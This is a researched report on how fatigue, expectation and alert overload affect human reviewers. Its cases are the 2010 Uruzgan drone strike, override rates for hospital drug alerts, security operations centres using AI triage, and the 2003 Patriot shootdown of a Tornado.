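US Air Force crews flew Predators, which are armed surveillance drones, over Afghanistan and Iraq from ground control stations in Nevada. Their seats did not move, so they avoided the sensory conflict that made soldiers ill in armoured vehicles. Their strain came from short sleep, night shifts and long hours of watching video. Laboratory experiments show fairly well how these affect attention, and the Air Force has tested and surveyed its own crews. It is much harder to prove that strain caused a particular mistake. In February 2010, a Predator crew's reports contributed to a strike on a convoy of civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Officials later blamed information overload, but the transcripts suggest that the crew's expectations mattered more.

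### Short sleep, night work and long watches

Sleep loss mainly impairs sustained attention. A tired person may respond normally for a while and then briefly fail to respond. *The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss* also describes weaker impulse control and poorer judgment. Night work adds to the problem because the body's internal clock is slow to adjust to a new routine, and people who work nights or start early in the morning get less deep sleep. Mackworth's clock test showed that long periods of watching reduce attention even in people who have slept well.

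In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published an experiment with 48 healthy adults, aged 21 to 38, on how the effects of short nights accumulate. The researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, according to *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* from soon.works. The others stayed awake for 88 hours. HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose* reports that the volunteers took tests of memory, attention and reaction time every two hours. A reaction slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

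By the end, the six-hour group had as many lapses and as poor a working memory as people who had missed a night's sleep. The four-hour group did worse, with losses equivalent to missing up to two nights, while the eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. The comparison with missed nights is weaker than the other comparisons because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to the sleepless group.

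Lapses rose almost linearly with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who spends six hours a night in bed is awake for at least 18 hours a day, accumulating more than two excess hours daily, or about 30 in two weeks. Lapses also rose steadily through a week of three-hour nights in a separate experiment with 66 volunteers, reported in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003).

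Van Dongen's volunteers were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then hardly changed, while their performance kept falling. The ratings did not distinguish the six-hour group from the four-hour group. People probably judge their fitness by how sleepy they feel, and that feeling levels off before the impairment does. Asking which crew member feels worst does not help much either, since *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness in sleep deprivation* (Leproult, 2003) found that the people who felt least alert were not reliably the ones who performed worst.

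Tired people sometimes judge their own impairment correctly. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, volunteers in a driving simulator who felt more impaired were generally more impaired. After drinking coffee, however, the sleep-deprived drivers felt better while their driving got worse. That is worrying for night crews, who may well use coffee to get through a shift.

In the same experiment, sleep loss slowed braking and lane changing by 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for alcohol. Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer had made a similar comparison in 2000, testing 39 people both during 28 hours without sleep and after measured doses of alcohol. After 17 to 19 hours awake, they did at least as badly on some tests as they had with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. After longer without sleep, they did as badly as at 0.1 percent. *Sleep Duration and Executive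 Function in Adults* also equates the effect of sleep loss on motor performance with blood alcohol levels of 0.05 to 0.1 percent.

*Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults* also describes two effects more directly relevant to target review: sleep loss does the most harm on dull tasks, and it makes people fall back on habit instead of acting towards their current goal. A tired reviewer who has approved every recommendation since midnight may therefore approve the next one out of habit.

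### Tests and surveys of Predator crews

Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force flight surgeon, took part in two studies of the crews at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The first, *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006), tested 28 pilots, camera operators and intelligence staff in spring 2005, while they were supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The volunteers wore wrist sensors that recorded when they moved and rested. Before and after a shift, they did mental arithmetic and spent ten minutes pressing a button whenever numbers appeared on a small display. The pilots also flew a short manoeuvre in a simulator, changing height, speed and direction at the same time.

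Alertness, arithmetic, flying and mood all got worse during a shift, whichever shift people worked. The effects tended to be weaker on the evening shift than on the night shift or the day shift, which began at 06:30. Nearly 55 percent of the volunteers had symptoms that might qualify as a sleep disorder caused by shift work. Many were also bored, and the more bored they were, the more slowly they reacted.

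Crews who changed shifts every week or two tended to do worse than those who changed every three months. However, the pilots and intelligence staff were all on the fast rotation and the camera operators were all on the slow one, so the difference could have come from their jobs rather than their schedules.

Thompson and colleagues also cite a 1998 Army study in which night work impaired drone operators only on long flights. On flights of eight to ten hours, the operators were worse at detecting and recognising targets at night, and slower to react. They showed no such decline on three-hour flights.

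After the first study, the squadron moved everyone to a monthly rotation, with six days of work followed by three days off. A year later, Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008) surveyed 66 pilots and camera operators for *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* and found essentially no improvement. The Predator crews reported more fatigue than crews of the E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft with a similarly demanding schedule. They slept an average of 6.4 hours a day, not much more than the group in Van Dongen's experiment that had six hours in bed. Nearly half were sleepy enough that it was likely to affect their work. Twenty-seven of the 66 reported a moderate or high chance of falling asleep at the controls during a very boring period.

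The respondents were volunteers who answered an online questionnaire, and the researchers had not validated the question about falling asleep. The staffing figures are more reliable. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each ground control station, while its parent command required 12. Tvaryanas and colleagues simulated four schedules and found none better than the one already in use. They concluded that the squadron had too few people and that rearranging shifts would not give the existing crews enough time to recover.

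Wayne Chappelle's group at the Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine surveyed more than 800 drone pilots and camera operators between 2009 and 2011. Nearly half reported high levels of stress and exhaustion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress*. They attributed the stress and exhaustion more often to long and erratic schedules than to what they had seen in combat.

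Cyber operators, who also fight from a desk, show a similar pattern. *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations* reports that fatigue, frustration and mental workload all rose significantly during an operation among cyber operators at the National Security Agency. Because the three rose together, it would be hard to tell which of them caused a mistake late in an operation. The Uruzgan strike raises the same difficulty, although there is a minute-by-minute record of what the operators said.

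### The convoy in Uruzgan

At about 03:00 on 21 February 2010, helicopters landed a US Special Forces team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers near the village of Khod to search for a bomb factory. The geographer Derek Gregory has reconstructed the night from the inquiry's transcripts and interviews. His account begins with the landing, in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020). The force was not allowed to search until 06:15. While waiting in the dark, it intercepted Taliban radio messages calling fighters together for an attack.

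Just before 05:00, the crew of a gunship spotted vehicles five or six kilometres away. An Air Force sergeant with the ground force was its air controller, relaying messages between its commander and the aircraft. He responded that "those vehicles are bad". At 05:09 the Predator crew had one of them on camera. Three minutes later, before anyone had identified a weapon, the controller radioed that they needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone associated with them.

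The Predator crew watched for about three and a half hours. It consisted of a pilot, a camera operator and an intelligence coordinator, who read out text messages from elsewhere. For most of that time they saw people as black-and-white infrared shapes. The camera could show detail or a wide area but not both, so the camera operator mostly followed the pickup in front, whose passengers were all men. The women and children were in the two vehicles behind. The crew could make out these vehicles more easily than the people inside, and they talked at length about whether one was a Chevrolet, a Jeep or a Ford.

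Analysts in Florida were watching the same video. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes how one of them watched the screen while another typed conclusions, which a "screener" passed to the coordinator in Nevada by chat. The pilot decided what to radio to the controller, who told the ground commander. The commander had brought no video receiver and could not see the chat. The Predator crew did not know this. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the chief screener was a civilian contractor with no direct line to the force in Khod.

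The times below show what happened to the analysts' main warnings. They come from the inquiry's records, as Gregory presents them in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

| Time | Analysts' message | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | One child, then two, beside one of the vehicles | "Two possible children" |
| 07:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving the area and are too far away to be outflanking the force | Nothing about this assessment |
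| After 07:30 | 21 men, no women, two possible children | The same, adding that the children were in their early teens |
| Soon afterwards | Only one adolescent | "Only one adolescent" |

The camera operator swore at the first report of a child and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, as The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* also recounts. The pilot asked why the analysts were so quick to identify children but not a rifle. A few minutes later, the crew thought they saw a scuffle at the pickup, and the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without consulting the analysts. The age estimate of "early teens" also came from the crew, and the analysts then confirmed it. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

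The analysts made mistakes too. They reported that there were no women in the convoy, although women had got out to pray with the men at dawn. If the crew had passed on every message exactly, the commander would still have heard this error, but he would also have heard that there were children and that the convoy seemed to be leaving.

The vehicles had turned west after two jets flew over. The ground commander concluded that the vehicles were trying to surround his force and thought they could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. The commander of the helicopter team he had called in thought it would take at least a couple of hours. These estimates mattered because the ground commander's authority to attack depended on an imminent threat. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) uses the strike to challenge the claim that the law of war is enough to protect civilians.

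The helicopters attacked with missiles and rockets when the convoy was about 15 kilometres from the force, nearly three times as far away as when the gunship had found it. They stopped when their crews saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present. The strike killed up to 23 civilians and wounded 12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

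### What the investigators blamed

Major General Timothy McHale led the official inquiry, and part of its file is public as DOD's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). He called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted the command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyse the situation for the ground commander. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) attributed the strike to failings in training, communication and decision-making. The US Air Force (2010) listed similar factors and added levels of experience. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior ones and ordered changes to training, including standard terms for crews to use under stress.

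Nearly a year after the strike, officials gave the New York Times a different explanation. They said the crew had to follow the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and did not pay enough attention to the reports of children (Shanker and Richtel, 2011, *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*). A senior officer, speaking anonymously, called this "information overload" and thought that slowing down and thinking deliberately would have prevented the deaths.

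Overload is a hazard of this work. Shanker and Richtel describe an analyst in Virginia who watched ten screens for 12 hours a day, with a phone at one ear, a pilot talking in the other and as many as 30 chats open. In Army tests, soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see targets right next to them.

Overload may have left the Predator crew less able to weigh what it heard, but it does not explain why the crew doubted reports of children so much more readily than signs of weapons. An overloaded person typically misses or forgets a message, and the crew did neither with the reports of children. The coordinator read them out almost as they arrived, and the crew argued about them. The coordinator also answered the analysts' message that the vehicles were leaving, and nine minutes later raised that possibility with the others before they dropped it. The crew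 was not busy all the time, either. It had time to discuss makes of car, and the convoy stood still for at least half an hour while the passengers made repairs.

The case for fatigue is weaker still. The military's summary of the findings does not mention it. Five in the morning in Uruzgan was half past four in the afternoon at the Predator's base in Nevada, and the crew had the convoy on screen until about eight in the evening. These hours fall within the evening shift of the 2005 study, on which crews were the least affected. The crew could still have been short of sleep from earlier shifts, but that is only a suspicion. The people who had been up all night were in Afghanistan, including the ground commander and the air controller. The controller was on the last mission of his tour and told McHale that his anxiety was high.

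The transcripts contain much more evidence that the crew expected, and wanted, to find an enemy. Early on, the pilot said he was "hoping we could make out a rifle". When the passengers later got out without rifles, the crew decided that the rifles were probably still in the vehicles. The crew also took the men's dawn prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. Over the whole period, observers positively identified only three weapons, possibly the same one seen three times, in a country where many people own a rifle. One of the Florida analysts told McHale that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way on their assessments."

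That analyst had been on the losing side of the argument. The pilot defended his decisions on other grounds, saying that treating the convoy as a possible threat was "the most conservative call" because it protected the soldiers on the ground. The intercepted messages gave him a reason to fear for them, and the controller had called the vehicles bad before the Predator found them. It is hard to tell eagerness from protectiveness from outside, and either would have led the crew to accept weak evidence of a threat and demand strong evidence of a child. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in the threshold for objecting rather than a loss of the ability to see. Sleep and a quieter control room would do little to correct it, but allowing the analysts to speak directly to the ground commander might have done more.

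The ground commander's position resembled that of an operator who approves software's recommendations, although no machine recommended this target and the strike is therefore not a case of automation bias. He could refuse the strike, and McHale praised him for holding off for hours. But he was judging a summary made by others, which left out the objections they had already dismissed.

### Relief and fresh eyes

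Remote crews have advantages over soldiers in a battle. They are in no danger, they can often watch a target for hours, and a rested crew can replace a tired one. The Pentagon concluded in its 2005 plan for unmanned aircraft that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance". The commander of an Air Force drone wing boasted that his crews "own time".

Soldiers under fire have none of this. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a 27-hour battle in eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had presumably been awake for longer than the 17 to 19 hours at which Williamson and Feyer's volunteers performed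 like people who had been drinking, but he blames the fact that every piece of information pointed the same way, not tiredness. The Predator crew in the Uruzgan strike was thousands of kilometres from the fighting, but the mistake there also came from matching intercepted messages to movements that somebody else had seen.

Remote crews can therefore avoid errors caused by exhaustion more easily, provided that their commanders rotate them. The squadron at Nellis had little more than half the crews it needed, so it could not do this. Air Force special operations units have had to waive their rest rules to cover extended shifts. Changing crews also carries a risk, because the new crew does not yet know the situation. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of air traffic control in which errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over.

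The shift change at the Special Forces command post in Kandahar during the Uruzgan operation shows both a drawback and a benefit of relieving staff. A captain with three weeks in the job had watched the video through the night without waking a senior officer. His replacement arrived at 07:35 and needed 15 to 20 minutes to catch up. The new captain saw that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and fetched the unit's lawyer, who advised that there were insufficient grounds for an airstrike. He was more experienced than the man he relieved, so his doubts can't be attributed to a night's sleep alone.

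The command post then agreed to have other helicopters stop the convoy and search it, if possible without firing. To tell the ground commander, the post would have had to send a chat message to the Predator crew. The crew's pilot would then have radioed the air controller, who would have asked the commander to switch on his satellite phone. The commander did not know about the plan when he ordered the attack.

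## Hospital and security alerts: why people learn to dismiss warnings

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings that people develop when most of the warnings they get have been false or useless. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence about it, because their software logs each warning and what the clinician did next. The Predator crew over Uruzgan had to weigh only a handful of reports about children, but family doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in New York each received more than 5,000 warnings and reminders from their software in a typical year, and ignored most of them.

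### How a drug alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the patient's record for allergies, for other medicines that might interact with the new one, and for an age or kidney condition that calls for a different dose. If the order breaks a rule, a warning appears, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. Many systems ask for a reason for the override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found that doctors most often answer that they will monitor the patient or that the patient has tolerated the drug before.

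A warning can follow its rule and still be useless. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt that asks doctors to verify which medicines a new patient was taking at home. Pharmacists have to do part of this work first, so a doctor who opens the list too early is reminded to do something that can't be done yet. A relevant alert can also appear at the wrong time. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* dismissed prompts that appeared when the clinician opened a patient's chart, because they interrupted the task the chart was opened for.

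### Override rates

Doctors override most drug alerts. Across the 23 studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, average override rates ranged from 46 to 96 percent. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated the average override rate for drug interaction warnings at 79.8 percent. At two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95 percent of 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for more than a third of the overrides, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The software there generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

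Many overrides are correct, so these figures do not show that doctors were careless. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, judge each override against the patient's chart and clinical guidelines. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent.

The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varied widely by type of alert and between studies. In one study of outpatients, it was 92 percent for allergy warnings but only 12 percent for kidney warnings. For kidney warnings, an intensive care study found 87.5 percent, while Becker's Hospital Review reported 2.2 percent at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Reviewers within the same study usually agreed with each other, so these gaps probably come from differences in the alerts, the patients or the standards applied.

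Inappropriate overrides can hurt people. Only five of the 23 studies looked for harm to patients, but all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

A high override rate, like a low refusal rate among targeting officers, is therefore poor evidence about the quality of review. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*. Only one stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes.

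Few published figures meet that standard. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres where the override rate for allergy warnings rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. Responsiveness fell, but the additional overrides could have been good decisions, since the rates don't separate appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones.

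### More alerts, repeated alerts and longer hours

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue at the New York clinics. Clinicians might be too overloaded with information to separate useful alerts from useless ones, or they might become desensitised to an alert the longer they are exposed to it. The study covered 112 clinicians and nearly 1.6 million alerts over three and a half years. Most alerts were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest were drug warnings.

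Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10 percent less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Their responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although desensitisation would predict a decline. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug warnings, so that rate had little room to fall.

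Overload from poor alerts fits these results better than desensitisation or workload does. However, Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed from the others in ways the records did not capture.

Software at UCLA Health in California alerted doctors when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, and for nearly two years they responded in 50 to 60 percent of visits. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses to the depression alert then fell gradually over many months, as Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) report in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*. The decline began before both a major software upgrade and the pandemic.

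Across 55,649 visits, doctors who had seen more than 720 alerts in the previous 90 days had 62 percent lower odds of responding than doctors who had seen fewer than 125. If the doctors who saw few alerts responded half the time, those who saw many would respond about 28 percent of the time. Doctors who saw more alerts may also have seen more patients, which Murad and colleagues did not adjust for. Ancker and colleagues found that patient numbers made no difference, which makes this explanation less likely, although they studied different clinics.

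Doctors' knowledge of a patient can affect their response to an alert more than how often they have seen it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 63 percent of 2,361 warnings. The figures imply an acceptance rate of 96 percent when the patient's record showed no earlier use of such a painkiller and 40 percent when it did. Acceptance was 60 percent in both 2020 and 2024, so a specific and fairly rare warning can keep its effect for years.

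There is less evidence about hours worked. Ancker and colleagues counted visits per year, so their study cannot show whether clinicians dismiss more alerts at the end of a long day. In a study on a children's ward, researchers filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses and recorded 11,745 bedside monitor alarms, of which only 50 required action, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of their shift, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) reports.

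The nurses took several minutes to respond to a typical alarm but averaged less than a minute when the alarm required action. They responded fastest when the monitor signalled a lethal heart rhythm. Fifty alarms are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that people who ignore most alarms can still recognise the important ones if the alarm or the patient provides a cue.

### Why dismissal can be reasonable

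The base rate is the share of cases in which the thing looked for is present. When it is low, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. If 1 percent of 10,000 cases are real, a detector that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest will produce 90 true alerts and 990 false ones.

| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
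| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only one alert in 12 is real, so an operator who dismisses all 1,080 without reading them is right 92 percent of the time but misses every real case the detector caught. Despite this high accuracy, the operator's d′ is zero, the same as that of an operator who approves every alert.

Whether dismissing every alert is sensible depends on how much time a check takes and how much harm a missed case does. Checking all the alerts takes 12 checks for each real case found, assuming that every check gives the right answer. Dismissing them all is the better choice if missing a case does less harm than spending the time on 12 checks, but probably not if a missed case may kill someone. But the clinician loses time to each check immediately, and nearly 40 percent of the visits in the UCLA study were scheduled for 15 minutes or less.

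Doctors seem to take the stakes into account. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in one emergency department overrode 64 percent of 102,887 alerts. The rate was 57 percent for the most severely ill patients and 69 percent for the least ill. A clinician in Boston told the interviewers for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* that false positives were tolerable for more serious matters.

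Overriding alerts can be reasonable when most are false, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that it can become so habitual that clinicians overlook the alerts that could prevent harm. Training can teach clinicians to distinguish true alerts from false ones if the alerts contain enough information. But it does not change the proportion of false alerts, so clinicians will keep learning from experience that dismissing an alert is nearly always right.

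Changing the detector can help more, particularly if the change reduces false alerts. If the detector in the example caught 99 percent of real cases instead of 90, one alert in 11 would be real, hardly an improvement. If it still caught 90 percent but wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the other cases, it would produce 90 true alerts and 99 false ones. Nearly half the alerts would then be real, and an operator would have good reason to read them.

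### A trial of fewer, better alerts

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested this remedy by limiting the software's warnings to drug interactions that were high-risk for intensive care patients. The units switched to the new system one at a time, in random order, so the researchers could compare each unit before and after the change. Among 9,887 patients, high-risk combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 drug administrations. Adjusted for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12 percent. Staff also monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky combination, and patients spent less time in intensive care, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024).

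This trial is more convincing than a study of override rates because it measured which drugs patients received. However, it does not isolate the effect of removing alerts, because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the trial introduced alerts instead of reducing them.

When nobody improves an alert system, staff may stop using it and lose the true alarms along with the false ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and reports that some hospitals disabled or avoided alarms because of the fatigue they had caused.

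### Security operations centres

Alerts are even less likely to be real in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's computers for intruders. Detection software flags suspicious logins, files and connections, and junior analysts decide which alerts to close and which to pass on for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts at one large centre were linked to real attacks. An analyst there could therefore close every alert unread and be right about 99.99 percent of the time.

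Security teams also receive more alerts than they can handle. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a company that sells detection software. The report found that the average team received 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 percent of them, and considered 83 percent false. The rest were not necessarily attacks, because an accurate alert may concern only something like an expired antivirus file.

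Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity or relying on the software's own risk scores. Ndichu and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out that a missed attack does far more damage than an unnecessary investigation. The evidence that a stream of false alerts worsens analysts' decisions is weaker than the hospital evidence and comes mostly from what analysts say about their own work.

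AI can reduce the number of alerts that reach security analysts. One system, DeepCASE, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge each group at once. In an evaluation that included real company data, it cut analysts' workload by 90 percent and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001 percent of cases, according to Ndichu and colleagues. *CORTEX* (2025) describes another system, AACT, which learns from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and pass on critical ones, with few misses.

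Over ten months, 45 analysts at one centre put 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4. The largest group, 31 percent, concerned understanding, analysing or writing computer commands. *REFINE* (2026) notes that analysts mainly used the model to understand alerts and seldom to decide what to do about them. The study did not measure whether their decisions improved. In a Microsoft trial of its own security assistant, 149 novices worked 26 percent faster and were 7 percent more accurate with it, but they knew whether they were using the assistant.

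AI has therefore reduced the number of alerts in the queue, but it is much less certain that it has reduced analysts' total workload. Only a small minority of the 87 core studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey tested systems in working centres, and the work left to analysts may be harder. Someone has to check the alerts that the software closed. Where an AI system investigates alerts itself, someone may also have to read its reasoning, which Conklin and colleagues say it produces faster than any person can review.

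Many alert filters learn from analysts' past decisions, so if overloaded analysts closed real attacks as false alarms, the software may learn to do the same. Fewer people would then have a chance to notice the mistake. *REFINE* also notes that most triage systems apply fixed rules, even though an organisation's view of which alerts matter keeps changing.

Conklin and colleagues imagine a submarine's fire control technician, who operates the combat systems, also watching a security display for nearly a thousand networked devices. An alert about a hidden intruder appears in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software, and some alerts never clear because they report faults that came with the system. The technician is busiest when the submarine is near the surface among many other vessels, which is also when an intrusion could do the most damage.

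Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the technician's workload from data such as depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. When the estimate is high, the AI would handle more routine alerts and show the technician only the riskiest parts of its reasoning. They acknowledge that this could train the technician to approve whatever remains without checking it, so the system would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly require the technician to review a sample. They have not tested the design, and they describe its central assumption, that such data can predict how well a person reviews alerts, as a hypothesis.

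### What carries over to weapons

A clinician usually dismisses a warning to continue an action already chosen, while a targeting officer may accept a recommendation to begin one. Hospital override rates therefore cannot be used to estimate how often officers approve wrong targets. But just as clinicians on a ward full of false alarms learn to dismiss warnings, officers may learn to approve recommendations that are usually sound. If 99 out of 100 recommendations are sound, an officer who approves everything is right 99 percent of the time. The hospital studies did not measure this tendency to approve, which is inferred from the base rates.

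The hospital evidence applies more directly to warnings about a target that an officer already intends to attack, such as a notice that the building is on a no-strike list, because the officer is then in much the same position as a prescribing doctor. If most such notices are out of date, officers may learn to click past them. Staff reportedly passed over warnings before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Dutch trial suggests making these warnings fewer and more accurate, but an army would have to choose carefully which ones to remove. Without a no-strike notice, an officer may have no other way of learning what the building is, whereas a doctor who no longer gets an interaction alert still knows the patient.

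Doctors also have more chances to correct a mistake than officers do. A doctor who overrides an alert can watch the patient and stop the drug, but an officer cannot undo a missile strike. Nurses can often find out within minutes whether an alarm was false, while officers may never learn whether the software identified a target correctly. They may therefore trust its recommendations because few errors are reported, even though reports are a poor measure of how often errors happen.

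Security analysts and targeting officers, unlike clinicians, face opponents who may want them to fail. Conklin and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to influence how many alerts appear. An enemy in war could use decoys to flood a targeting system with false detections, to hide real targets or wear down the people who review the detections. Tests of those reviewers on ordinary days would then overestimate how well they judge targets during such an attack.

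## Air defence crews: Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews spend most of a watch waiting for attacks that do not come. When a warning appears, they may have a minute or less to decide whether it is real. They risk their own lives and those of the people they protect if they dismiss a real missile, and the lives of a friendly aircrew if they believe a false warning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot missile system twice believed false warnings and killed three coalition airmen. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, although the ship's computers correctly showed that the airliner was climbing.

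### How a Patriot crew works

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and a computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, by how it flies and whether it answers a radio query. The query is part of Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which a device on a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. Riggs went to Kuwait with a Patriot battalion for a Dallas television station. His report, *Blue On Blue* (2004), describes two soldiers side by side in the control station, each watching a screen. One uses a joystick to "hook" a symbol and find out more about it. A command centre coordinates the battalion's batteries.

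Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A wrong shot there mattered little compared with a nuclear explosion. Patriot works lower, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly and objects are harder to tell apart. Its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

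John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. His early work supported the case against using its automatic mode to engage aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode at all. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for people to control each step. The Army was delighted with the results and began to rely on the automatic mode while cutting its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect.

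Coalition flights so outnumbered Iraqi missiles in 2003 that even rare classification errors were dangerous. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles, almost as many as the real ones the crews engaged.

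### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They queried it through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no answer and fired. They had about one minute to decide, according to the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

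The software's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered the many kinds in use around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

The crew had few ways to check the symbol. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see headquarters' wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Their equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working, but the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its own crew did not know about. The most likely cause was a power failure, in which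 case the Tornado might not have responded in Mode 1 either.

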